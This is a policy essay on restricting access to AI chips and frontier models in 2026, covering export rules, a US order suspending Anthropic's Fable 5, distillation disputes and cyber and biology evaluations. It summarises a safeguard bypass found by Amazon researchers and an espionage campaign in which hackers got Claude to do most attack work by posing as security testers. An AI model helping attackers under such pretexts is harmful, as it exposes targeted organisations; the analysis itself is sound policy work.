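ChinaTalk has published a forecast of how long the remote-access rule will delay China's growth in computing power. If China reaches in June a level that it would otherwise have reached in March, the delay is three months. In the forecast, every additional 10 percent of China's rented computing power that the rule stops adds a little over a month to the delay at the end of 2028, so a six-month delay would require stopping roughly half of the renting.

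A simpler calculation gives a similar result. IFP expects China's supply to nearly double in 2027. If it doubles every year, losing a third of it sets China back by seven months, the time the remaining two-thirds would take to grow back to the original amount. If the rule is only half as effective and China loses a sixth, the setback is about three months. China's models should be delayed less than its computing power, since Chinese developers can still learn from American research.

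How much renting the rule will stop depends largely on decisions that officials have not yet made. BIS will judge each licence application individually and has not published a list of the factors it will consider. It will also decide how broadly to read the exception for recommendation systems. This could matter a lot because the operator of the two largest data centres in the Malaysian state of Johor gets 69 percent of its revenue from one customer, which ChinaTalk thinks is ByteDance. BIS has said that the Treasury and the National Security Council directed how the rule was written, and ChinaTalk doubts that the Department of Commerce will enforce it vigorously.

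Chinese companies are also looking to rent computing power elsewhere. Moonshot has been trying in Europe, and a consultant quoted in the Hindustan Times suggests that middlemen might lease it in Japan or Kazakhstan. As written, the rule applies in those places too, but a data centre may not know whom a customer is acting for. Chinese companies might also rent more inside the United States until BIS closes that gap, as ChinaTalk expects it to. The largest Chinese companies also have stockpiles of Nvidia chips.

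In the rule's first two weeks, Nvidia reportedly told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping servers to the four south-east Asian countries that the rule names, and Moonshot reportedly gave up a $150 million deal for chips in Indonesia. Some of this may be temporary caution while lawyers read the rule. Data centres with existing Chinese customers have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence, so in early December Chinese companies probably still had access to most of the computing power they were renting in early November.

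## Restrictions on access to the models themselves in 2026

Chip controls limit which models a rival can build. In 2026, companies and governments also restricted access to finished models, in one case within a few hours. American companies or officials were responsible for four of the five main cases, and China's commerce ministry for the other.

### A model for selected partners

In the spring of 2026, Anthropic had a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, that was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic gave access only to partners in a programme called Project Glasswing, including Amazon, Microsoft and Google, in order "to secure the world's most critical software", as Gold quotes the company. The partners could use the model to find and repair flaws before attackers got hold of something similar.

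This restriction was based on nonproliferation, since it shut out American criminals as well as Chinese spies. Anthropic imposed it before release, so nobody lost a service they relied on, and there was no emergency. The main drawback was that a private company decided whose software was critical, and foreign software makers it left out had nowhere to appeal.

On 9 June Anthropic released a newer model in two versions, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which differed only in their safeguards. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to Glasswing partners. Fable 5 had much stronger safeguards and went on general sale, so the public could now use the model but not its most dangerous capabilities. A reliable way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards would have given the public those capabilities too.

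### The order of 12 June

Three days after Fable 5's release, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed the letter that barred foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to the Miami Herald's *The White House asks Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 days after release*. The government had learned that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Officials said the workaround gave Fable 5 the abilities of Mythos 5.

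Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) disputes that. The researchers had gotten Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to show how an attacker could exploit one. When Anthropic tried the same tasks on other models, several weaker ones found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tested, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot, could produce the demonstration. If Anthropic is right, the order kept nothing dangerous from foreigners who lost access to Fable 5, because they could get the same help from a Chinese model.

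Anthropic ran these tests itself and wanted access to its product restored, so independent results would be more convincing. It does report that testers at the Commerce Department's own Center for AI Standards and Innovation found both the original and the improved safeguards extraordinarily strong.

Haste clearly made the order more disruptive. It took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check its customers' nationality in real time, so it cut off Americans too. With a few weeks' notice, it might have built such a check. Haste may also have changed the decision itself. If officials had spent a few days trying the same tasks on other models, they might have seen less reason to act. By the end of June, Anthropic had been working with several agencies on AI security for about ten weeks, so officials knew whom to ask.

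In the officials' defence, a government can restore access to a model but can't undo a cyberattack. If they saw even a small chance that anyone could turn Fable 5 into Mythos 5, it was reasonable to suspend the model first and test it afterwards. But this reasoning supports suspending it for everybody.

Export-control law may explain why the order singled out foreigners. Just Security points out that without broader AI safety rules, the Commerce Department may have no tool except private export-control orders to individual companies. If so, officials were worried about proliferation and used a law about foreigners because they had no better one. Others suspected that the government was targeting Anthropic, which the Department of War had designated a supply chain risk in February. The Commerce Department could have answered that suspicion by publishing its reasons for the order.

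Anthropic objected that a narrow gap in the safeguards was no reason to recall a product used by what it called hundreds of millions of people. It argued that the same standard, applied to every company, would essentially stop the release of new frontier models. A workable standard would have to distinguish serious gaps from trivial ones, and Anthropic later proposed grading them by four criteria:

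- how much the gap adds to what people can already do with other tools;
- how many kinds of attack it helps with;
- how little skill an attacker needs to use it;
- how easily someone could discover it.

On Anthropic's account, Amazon's finding would score close to zero on the first of these.

On 26 June the government let a set of American organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. According to *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* (Stanciuc, 2026), Anthropic agreed in exchange to tell the government about malicious activity, to search for security risks and deal with them, and to help write standards for later models. It also promised officials earlier access to its most advanced models and their safeguards, as well as staff and computing power for government tests. In more than 99 percent of cases, a new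 filter on Fable 5 blocks the method Amazon reported, but it also blocks harmless programming work more often.

None of these conditions is about China, which supports the view that the worry was misuse by anyone. Lutnick still described the outcome partly as a way to "strengthen America's leadership in AI".

The order lasted 18 days, but Anthropic's commitments remained in place after it ended. According to Noqta (2026), a Tunisian technology site, Lutnick warned in his letter that the controls could return if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its promises. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, calls the result a "fragile truce". The government gained continuing influence over a company's releases through a short emergency, without a new law from Congress.

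### The request to OpenAI

By the end of June, the White House had also asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small number of government-approved partners. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) describes them as vetted partners. The stated reason for the request was the model's advanced capabilities, so this too was nonproliferation. OpenAI replied that it did not "believe this kind of government access process should become the long-term default."

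The arrangement resembled Project Glasswing, except that the government approved the partners. Everyone else, including Americans, had to wait, but nobody lost a model they were already using. The government's request also had no legal force, so OpenAI could have refused, and there was no licence requirement to lift afterwards. Refusing may have been hard while the government was keeping a competitor's best models off the market.

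The two cases are only weak evidence that governments should act before a release and by agreement. Doing so would have spared Anthropic's customers, but the government got the report about Fable 5 only after the model was on sale, so it could not have acted on the report sooner. It had also been in conflict with Anthropic for months, which may explain its harsher treatment of the company better than haste does.

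These few cases show that a government can cut off a commercial model worldwide in one evening and reverse itself within three weeks. They can't show how often such alarms are justified, because nobody outside government knows how many similar reports officials received and ignored. They also can't show whether a restriction prevented an attack. The American cases involved much the same officials and companies within a few months, so they are closer to one episode than to several independent tests.

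### The dispute over distillation

In September 2026, Anthropic said it had detected several Chinese developers, including Zhipu and Moonshot, distilling its models without permission and had stopped them, according to VOA. OpenAI said it had stopped an attempt to extract its models' protected reasoning, the intermediate steps it does not show to customers. It linked part of the activity to people associated with Moonshot.

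Moonshot denied the accusation and attributed Kimi K3's gains to changes in the model's architecture. That doesn't fully rebut the accusation, because a better architecture could account for most of a model's quality even if its developer had also collected a competitor's answers.

Settling the dispute would take both the American companies' account records, which could show who sent the questions, and Moonshot's training data, the only evidence that could show whether the answers were used to train Kimi K3.

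This case is the closest of the five to denial, although the companies are protecting their business rather than carrying out a policy. They would object to an American competitor doing the same thing, but the developers they named are Chinese. There is also a nonproliferation argument, because Zhipu and Moonshot publish the weights of many of their models, and a model trained on another model's answers may lack that model's safeguards.

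Haste matters less here, because the companies are in a long contest with people who keep looking for new ways to collect answers. The bigger problem is wrongly flagging honest users. Suppose 100 of a company's 100,000 heaviest users are distilling its model. A detector that catches 95 percent of them and wrongly flags 1 percent of the others will flag 95 distillers and 999 honest users. Those 999 could easily include a foreign university that sends the model thousands of similar questions to study it.

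### China's draft export curbs

On 16 October 2026, China's Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) and its science ministry proposed adding 40 technologies to the catalogue of technologies that Chinese exporters may not send abroad or may send only with a licence. Twenty-three concern AI, and the rest are in biomedicine and solar power. The draft would ban the export of six of the AI technologies and require a licence for the other 17, according to the Beijing law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal.

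The bans are fairly narrow. They cover AI that writes malicious code and disguises it from defences, for example, and AI agents used in defence or core government systems. The licence requirements cover much more, including tools for finding software vulnerabilities, designs for AI chips and methods of linking more than 10,000 of them. The entry that matters most for foreign users covers the core technology of large models, including their weights, source code and architecture. Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) explains that a model falls under this entry if it meets any one of three thresholds:

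- its developer trained it with at least 10^26 operations;
- it has at least 2 trillion parameters, the learned numbers in its weights;
- it ranks in the world's top ten in certain respects at the time of export.

ChinaTalk (2026) compared these thresholds with Chinese models. None of those released by 20 October had reached 10^26 operations, and the largest had used about a fifth of that. Four had more than 2 trillion parameters, among them Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Max. Chinese developers are short of computing power, so they often build very large models that use only a small share of their parameters for each answer. Counting parameters catches such models much better than counting operations, though a developer could avoid a licence by keeping a model just below 2 trillion parameters.

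The ranking threshold is the vaguest. The draft does not name a ranking, and it counts usage, safety and training efficiency as well as performance. The threshold would not become obsolete every few years, as the old limits on supercomputers did, because there will always be a top ten. But rank does not measure danger. The threshold would cover ten models even if none could help someone attack a power grid, and it might cover only ten if 30 could.

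Much also depends on how a foreigner gets the model:

| Way of getting a restricted model | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| An app, a website or a connection to the developer's servers | No licence needed |
| Weights that are already public | Outside the controls |
| A new open-weight release | Automatic licence or similar |
| A copy on the Chinese developer's own cloud abroad | Automatic licence or similar |
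| A private copy on a foreign company's servers | Ordinary licence |

The American order of June stopped people from using a model on its maker's servers. China's draft would instead control who has a copy of a model, and would leave use on the maker's servers unrestricted. As protection against criminals, the draft has the same gap as the American rule on model weights of January 2025. A Malaysian bank would need a licence for a private copy of a model, even though the developer could publish that model worldwide with automatic approval.

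Public comments on the draft catalogue closed on 15 November, and on 3 December *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, still described it as a proposed amendment.

However, one part is already in force. Since 16 October, exporters have had to register before transferring a listed technology abroad, licensing it to a foreigner or letting a foreign owner take control of it, even if the deal was already under way. ChinaTalk found no earlier revision of the catalogue with such a requirement, and thinks officials want to see what companies are exporting before deciding what to license.

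The rule on foreign owners resembles the case of Manus, a Chinese maker of AI agents that had moved to Singapore. Meta agreed to buy the company in December 2025, but a Chinese security review led to the deal being reversed.

The Chinese government acted less hastily than the US government had in June. According to Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China’s AI Export Controls* (2026), Chinese officials had been talking since June with companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu about limiting foreign access to the best Chinese models. Only the registration requirement took effect without public comment.

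### Imitation, retaliation or safety

The ministry's spokesperson defended the measures on nonproliferation grounds, telling reporters that terrorists or other malicious groups might use some of these technologies to attack critical infrastructure and that AI should stay under human control. The spokesperson also said the measures were not aimed at any country.

China was partly imitating other countries. Its threshold of 10^26 operations is the one American officials used, and the spokesperson said that China had consulted international practice. But a government can copy the form of a rule for any purpose, so the imitation is weak evidence of why China wanted one.

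The best evidence for retaliation is a precedent. In August 2020, three weeks after President Trump ordered a ban on dealings with ByteDance, MOFCOM added AI technologies, including one for personalised recommendations, to the same catalogue, according to Clifford Chance's *The Legal Landscape for Artificial Intelligence in Mainland China*. The timing in 2026 also fits, because the discussions in Beijing began in the same month as the order against Anthropic's models.

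But when China retaliated in 2026, it usually said so. In June it restricted exports to ten American entities, which MOFCOM (2026) called a response to an American list of "Chinese military companies". In August it announced five measures against American restrictions on Chinese drones, telecoms equipment and other goods, and called them countermeasures, according to *米連邦通信委員会（FCC）等による措置に対する中国の一連の対抗措置* (2026) by the Japanese trade-security centre CISTEC. China made no such claim about the October draft, which covers buyers in every country. The draft also came a month before the American rule on rented computing power, so it can't have been a response to that rule.

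In November, China extended its suspension of export controls on gallium and other materials bound for the United States, according to Global Times' *China to continue suspending export controls of dual-use items* (2026). A government seeking escalation would be unlikely to do that. But a government that wants to keep a truce has good reason not to call a new control retaliation, and it could still refuse American applications later.

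Protecting Chinese industry explains more of the draft than safety does. Safety explains the entries on malicious code and vulnerabilities, but not the chip designs and minority-language translation software on the AI list, or the solar cells covered by the same announcement. Chinese models had gained on American ones over the summer, so there was more to protect. The state-run Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) cites experts who wanted to prevent an outflow of core technologies. In The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026), the consultant Ryan Etzcorn says the draft is "more than routine maintenance" and notes that it targets industries where China has a growing edge.

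The likeliest explanation is therefore industrial protection, with some real security measures and a threshold borrowed from America. How the ministry handles applications would be better evidence than anything its spokesperson says:

| If the ministry | The likeliest motive is |
|---|---|
| Refuses American buyers what it lets others have | Retaliation |
| Eases the rules whenever Washington eases its own | Bargaining |
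| Stops the open release of a model that is good at cyberattacks | Safety |
| Mostly blocks foreign takeovers and private sales | Industrial protection |

### Allies and foreign researchers

The June order applied to allies and rivals alike. Its terms covered the British staff of the UK's AI Security Institute, which had helped to test Fable 5's safeguards before release. When the government allowed access to Mythos 5 again on 26 June, it approved only American organisations. On 30 June, Anthropic was still working with officials to restore access for its foreign partners in Project Glasswing.

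This was an odd result for a measure against cyberattacks. Hospitals in Lyon and Ohio often run the same software, so an attacker who finds a flaw in it can attack both. Denying French defenders a tool for repairing such flaws makes French hospitals less safe without making American ones safer. A nonproliferation policy would normally try to keep supplying trusted defenders in any country, as Project Glasswing had done.

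China's draft would cause foreigners less sudden harm, because they could keep using Chinese models online and keep any weights they had already downloaded. Foreign researchers could also benefit from the automatic licences the ministry offers for some joint research. The spokesperson promised extra help for members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, a body China proposed in 2025, so members may get Chinese technology more easily than other countries.

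The obvious way for a company in Tunisia or Saudi Arabia to protect itself against another American cutoff is to run an open-weight model on its own computers, where no foreign government can switch it off. Many of the best open-weight models are Chinese, so the June order may have helped Chinese developers find customers.

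## The proliferation case for restricting access

An open-weight model is just as useful to a criminal as to a company in Tunisia. Some abilities are dangerous if many people have them, and a developer can't recall a model's weights after publishing them. This argument for nonproliferation doesn't depend on the existence of a rival state.

The risk depends on how many people or companies have the model, whatever their nationality. Suppose each holder has a one in 1,000 chance per year of using it for a serious attack. If ten companies hold the model, the chance of at least one attack in a year is about 1 percent. If 10,000 people hold it, an attack is almost certain, even if they all live in friendly countries.

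The proliferation argument doesn't depend on how close a rival is or what it intends, since someone always wants to do harm. The other four conditions (stakes, effectiveness, use of the time gained and necessity) still apply.

### Attacks on a simulated network

The best evidence concerns cyberattacks. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has built a simulated company network called "The Last Ones", with about 20 machines and a 32-step route from a first foothold to full control. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete the route. A model starts with access to the network and can use up to 100 million tokens, the fragments of text it reads and writes.

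AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, from April 2026, reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the route. Anthropic was then sharing the model only with selected partners. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* added a newer version of the model and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. In July, AISI and CAISI, the US Commerce Department's testing centre, published figures for two Chinese open-weight models in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

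| Model | Weights | Completed runs out of 10 | Average steps reached, out of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Closed | 0 | 16 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April | Closed | 3 | 22 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, May | Closed | 6 | – |
| GPT-5.5 | Closed | 3 | – |
| GLM-5.2 | Open | 0 | 11 |
| Kimi K3 | Open | 1 | 17 |

With ten attempts each, the difference between three successes and six could easily be luck. The network was also an easier target than many real ones, because nobody was defending it and setting off alarms carried no penalty. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, poorly defended company systems once it was inside them, but couldn't say how it would do against good defences.

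AISI also sets models shorter tasks that each test a particular skill. No model could complete the expert-level ones before April 2025. A year later, Mythos Preview succeeded at them 73 percent of the time. In February 2026 AISI estimated that the length of tasks models could reliably complete, measured by how long an expert would take, had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded that trend. There are only six tasks of the longest kind, and the two models solved nearly all of them, so AISI can't tell how much further their abilities extend.

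### How soon open-weight models catch up

In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, AISI compared open-weight models with closed ones on 70 of those shorter tasks and on its simulated networks. The open-weight model GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well on the short tasks as closed models released four months earlier, and about as well on the networks as one released almost seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. These closed models all came out before Mythos Preview, so the estimate can't be used to predict how long open-weight developers will need to match that model's larger jump in ability.

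Kimi K3 gives an early indication of how far open-weight models trail the leading American ones. Moonshot released it on 16 July and has since published its weights, according to TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. It completed The Last Ones, a simulated network attack, once, just over three months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. But on average it completed only about as many steps as Claude Opus 4.6, which was five months older. It did worse at writing attack code for 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* gives its score as 32 percent, compared with an average of 76 percent for the leading American models.

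A one-in-ten success rate may be enough for an attacker, because ten tries would have about a 65 percent chance of at least one success. Tries are also cheap. AISI estimated that a full run on one of its networks cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro, compared with about $85 for the older closed models. Against a real company, however, several failed attempts would probably alert somebody.

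The gap may be smaller for an ordinary criminal than it is in these scores, because UK AISI and CAISI tested the American models with their safeguards switched off, and the public versions have them on. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. Someone who can't get past the safeguards of a stronger American model may therefore get more help from a weaker Chinese one.

### Novices in a laboratory

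The evidence on biology is less clear. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, models outperform experts with doctorates at answering open-ended questions in biology and chemistry, writing laboratory instructions, and solving problems that come up in the lab. But someone with good instructions may still be unable to carry them out.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested this with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience. Participants had eight weeks to work alone on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus as a stand-in. Half, chosen at random, could use only the internet, while the other half could also use the leading AI models of mid-2025, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests.

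Four of the 77 people with AI completed the three central tasks (5.2 percent), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). AI therefore made no detectable difference on the main measure, though it may have helped a little. The AI group had a higher success rate at 21 of the 22 stages the researchers tracked. In a later analysis of all the tasks together, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74, which would mean AI was a hindrance, to 2.6.

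The trial was too small to settle the question. The researchers had expected about 19 percent of the internet group and 40 percent of the AI group to finish. Because so few people finished, the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting an effect that doubled the odds of success. Newer models may also help more, but the researchers supplied the laboratory and the materials, which a real attacker would have to get.

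Trained biologists might benefit more than novices. On one task the models often gave wrong answers, and Hong and colleagues suggest that novices may not know enough to spot such errors or ask the right follow-up questions. If so, the most dangerous users are experts, who are hard to keep out because their expertise also makes them look like legitimate customers.

### A real espionage campaign

In September 2025 Anthropic discovered that hackers were using its programming tool, Claude Code, to attack organisations' systems. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. The hackers targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies and government agencies, and broke into a few. They persuaded Claude to help by pretending to work for security firms that were testing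 defences.

Anthropic estimates that AI did 80 to 90 percent of the hands-on work, while people chose the targets and approved the important steps. Claude's results sometimes included passwords that didn't work, so the hackers had to check the results.

Anthropic could detect the campaign because the hackers were using its service. It investigated for ten days, banned the accounts as it found them and notified victims. It could not have done this if the hackers had run downloaded weights on their own computers. But some of the break-ins had succeeded before the bans, and outsiders can't check most of what Anthropic reported because the company holds the records.

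### The harm a model adds

The hackers mostly used security tools that anyone can download, and a well-funded state group could probably have carried out a similar campaign without Claude. The case for restriction therefore depends on marginal risk, the harm a model adds beyond what people could already do. In this campaign, Claude mainly added labour. If people do only 10 to 20 percent of the work, the same staff could attack five to ten times as many targets, though dealing with Claude's mistakes would reduce that number somewhat.

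Hong and colleagues measured marginal risk by giving both groups internet access. Anthropic also appealed to marginal risk in June 2026, when it argued that weaker models could do what officials feared from Fable 5.

Developers can misuse the idea by always comparing a new model with the latest one available. If ten releases in a row each make attacks 7 percent more common, each one looks fairly harmless, but together they nearly double the number of attacks. Testers can avoid this by also comparing each model with a fixed starting point, such as the internet without AI.

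A small increase in probability can also matter a lot if the harm is large enough. Suppose there is a one in 1,000 chance each year that somebody causes a pandemic that kills ten million people. Making that 1.4 times as likely would add an average of 4,000 deaths a year. Hong and colleagues' estimate doesn't show that AI has such an effect, since it covers single laboratory tasks and is very uncertain.

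Governments can also use marginal risk to decide when to lift a restriction. Once criminals can download an equally capable model, keeping the original from the public achieves little. AISI's comparisons could therefore serve as a test for removing restrictions, which most export controls lack.

### What four to seven months are worth

If open-weight models trail by four to seven months, restricting a closed model can't keep its abilities from criminals for long. Mythos Preview was announced on 7 April, so that lag would put an equally capable open-weight model between early August and early November 2026. This estimate is rough because a larger jump in capability may take longer to match.

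AISI describes the gap as preparation time for defenders. How much it is worth depends on what they do with it. Suppose a new model can find a serious flaw in the systems of 10,000 hospitals and small companies:

| Share of exposed systems repaired each month | Still exposed after 4 months | Still exposed after 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 5% | About 8,100 | About 7,000 |
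| 15% | About 5,200 | About 3,200 |

Four months of fast repairs protect more systems than seven months of slow ones. If nobody repairs anything, the restriction only postpones the damage.

*Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes how AISI used frontier models to look for faulty settings in its own cloud systems. Schools and small hospitals rarely have engineers who could do the same. Giving a model only to large technology companies helps these institutions if the companies fix the software that the institutions use, but the institutions still have to install the updates.

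In cybersecurity, each stronger model gives defenders with early access another head start. A head start of a few months helps less in biology, because developing and distributing a vaccine takes much longer than sending a software fix to millions of computers, which a company can do overnight. The extra time is still useful if governments use it to take other precautions, such as requiring companies that sell synthetic DNA to check what their customers order.

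### The case for resilience

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, want governments to reject nonproliferation and concentrate on such precautions. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that AI is a powerful but ordinary technology that people can keep under control. They favour resilience, which means making society better able to withstand and recover from harm.

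Critics of restricting access doubt that restrictions can last. Many organisations already publish their code, data and training methods, and training keeps getting cheaper. Any well-funded state can afford to build a strong model, and criminals can ignore licensing rules. Governments would need increasingly harsh measures to keep restrictions effective.

Narayanan and Kapoor also think that restrictions create dangers by concentrating AI in a few companies. If many products depend on the same model, attackers can exploit one flaw in all of them, as computer worms did with Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. Only those companies' researchers would have the deep access that safety research needs. If governments rely on keeping a model secret, a single leak or theft can defeat the policy.

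Instead, they would put defences where the attacks happen. Controlling dangerous materials can stop a bioterrorist whether he learned his methods from a chatbot or a website. In cybersecurity, they think automated tools for finding flaws tend to help defenders more than attackers. Anyone can download these tools, which have outperformed people for years, but defenders have better access to their own systems than attackers do.

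They also object that nobody can reliably estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe, because there are no similar past events to count. A government that restricts people's freedom based on such an estimate is relying on a belief that reasonable citizens may reject.

Kapoor and Narayanan returned to the subject in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), a reply to the journalist Derek Thompson. They judge how extraordinary a measure is by how much it acts on harms nobody has demonstrated, burdens people who aren't responsible for those harms, and bypasses normal government. The June order against Anthropic arguably did all three.

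They also explain why governments find emergency measures tempting. Resilience requires new laws, funding and cooperation among agencies, which Washington is bad at, whereas a president can restrict a company on his own. If this explanation is right, governments may choose emergency measures because those are easier, even when resilience would work better.

### How supporters of restriction reply

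A flaw-finding tool protects a system only if somebody repairs the flaws it finds, while an attacker needs just one unrepaired flaw. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that AI could again give attackers the advantage for a while, and that many schools, hospitals and power grids are at real risk. They also concede that restricting access might help in the short run. But they say that if it gains only a few months, the urgent task is to prepare for everyone having the capability.

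Supporters of restriction can agree, and add that defenders can't prepare if attackers get a new model on the same day. A short restriction may give resilience measures time to work. A hospital, for example, can improve its defences during the delay, so it doesn't have to rely on restriction alone.

Advocates of restriction can also point out that if a developer holds back a harmless model for six months, the public loses only six months of benefits, whereas publishing a dangerous model's weights cannot be undone. When nobody knows how dangerous a model is, this is a good reason to test it before publishing the weights, but a poor reason to wait for proof that it is harmless, because no developer could provide that.

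*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, rejects the premise that AI is a normal technology. It predicts a profound jump in AI's capabilities within two to ten years and disputes the claim that advanced AI will spread slowly. The speed of that spread matters more for jobs than for misuse because, as Kapoor and Narayanan point out, an attacker doesn't have to wait for a large organisation to adopt AI. But a sudden jump in capabilities would leave defenders less time. Kapoor and Narayanan also acknowledge that open models could be dangerous if uncontrollable superintelligence is possible.

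*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a post on the forum LessWrong, rejects the premise that AI is a normal technology but suggests that opposing more restrictions may still be right, because if AI is so powerful, it is especially important not to slow down defenders.

### Where denial helps and where it gets in the way

Denying a rival access and preventing proliferation sometimes require the same action. When Anthropic banned the hackers in 2025, it stopped a rival state from misusing its model. Chip controls can also serve both aims, because slowing Chinese developers of open-weight models gives defenders more time. Kapoor and Narayanan consider chip controls a modest measure that is far more effective at preserving a country's lead than at stopping the spread of dangerous abilities.

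However, the shortage of chips may also be one reason Chinese companies publish their weights. If the controls extend the lag from four months to six, defenders get two more months to prepare for each new ability. But if the shortage also leads a company to publish a dangerous model that it would otherwise have kept on its own servers, criminals get permanent access to it.

America can't prevent this alone. UK AISI and CAISI published their assessment of Kimi K3 on 23 July, four days before Moonshot's deadline for releasing the weights. They could warn people about the model, but only Moonshot or the Chinese government could have stopped the release. The licence offers little protection either. The conditions TechInformed describes are commercial, such as separate agreements for some businesses that sell access to the model, and criminals would ignore them.

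The Chinese government says it shares the worry about terrorists, but its draft export rules would make open releases easy to approve. The rules also seem designed partly to protect Chinese secrets. The Straits Times reports that they cover large models trained on "important data", which China defines as information whose leak could endanger national security, the economy or public safety. A model trained on public websites could be just as good at cyberattacks.

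America would therefore need China's help to keep dangerous open-weight models from criminals. China has less reason to help while America is trying to hold back Chinese AI in general. Publishing their best models wins Chinese companies users abroad, and China would gain little by stopping them if America would restrict their chips anyway. America could offer some access to chips in return, but that would weaken its policy of denying them to China.

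A proposal called "Chips for Peace", which Hatz reviews, is meant to combine the two aims. Participating countries would regulate their most advanced AI, share its benefits widely, and withhold chips and other essentials only from countries that stayed out. Critics warn that such clubs could deepen the division between technologically advanced countries and the rest, a criticism also made of the nuclear treaties. But if China were free to join, it could get chips by accepting the same limits as every other member, which current American controls don't allow.
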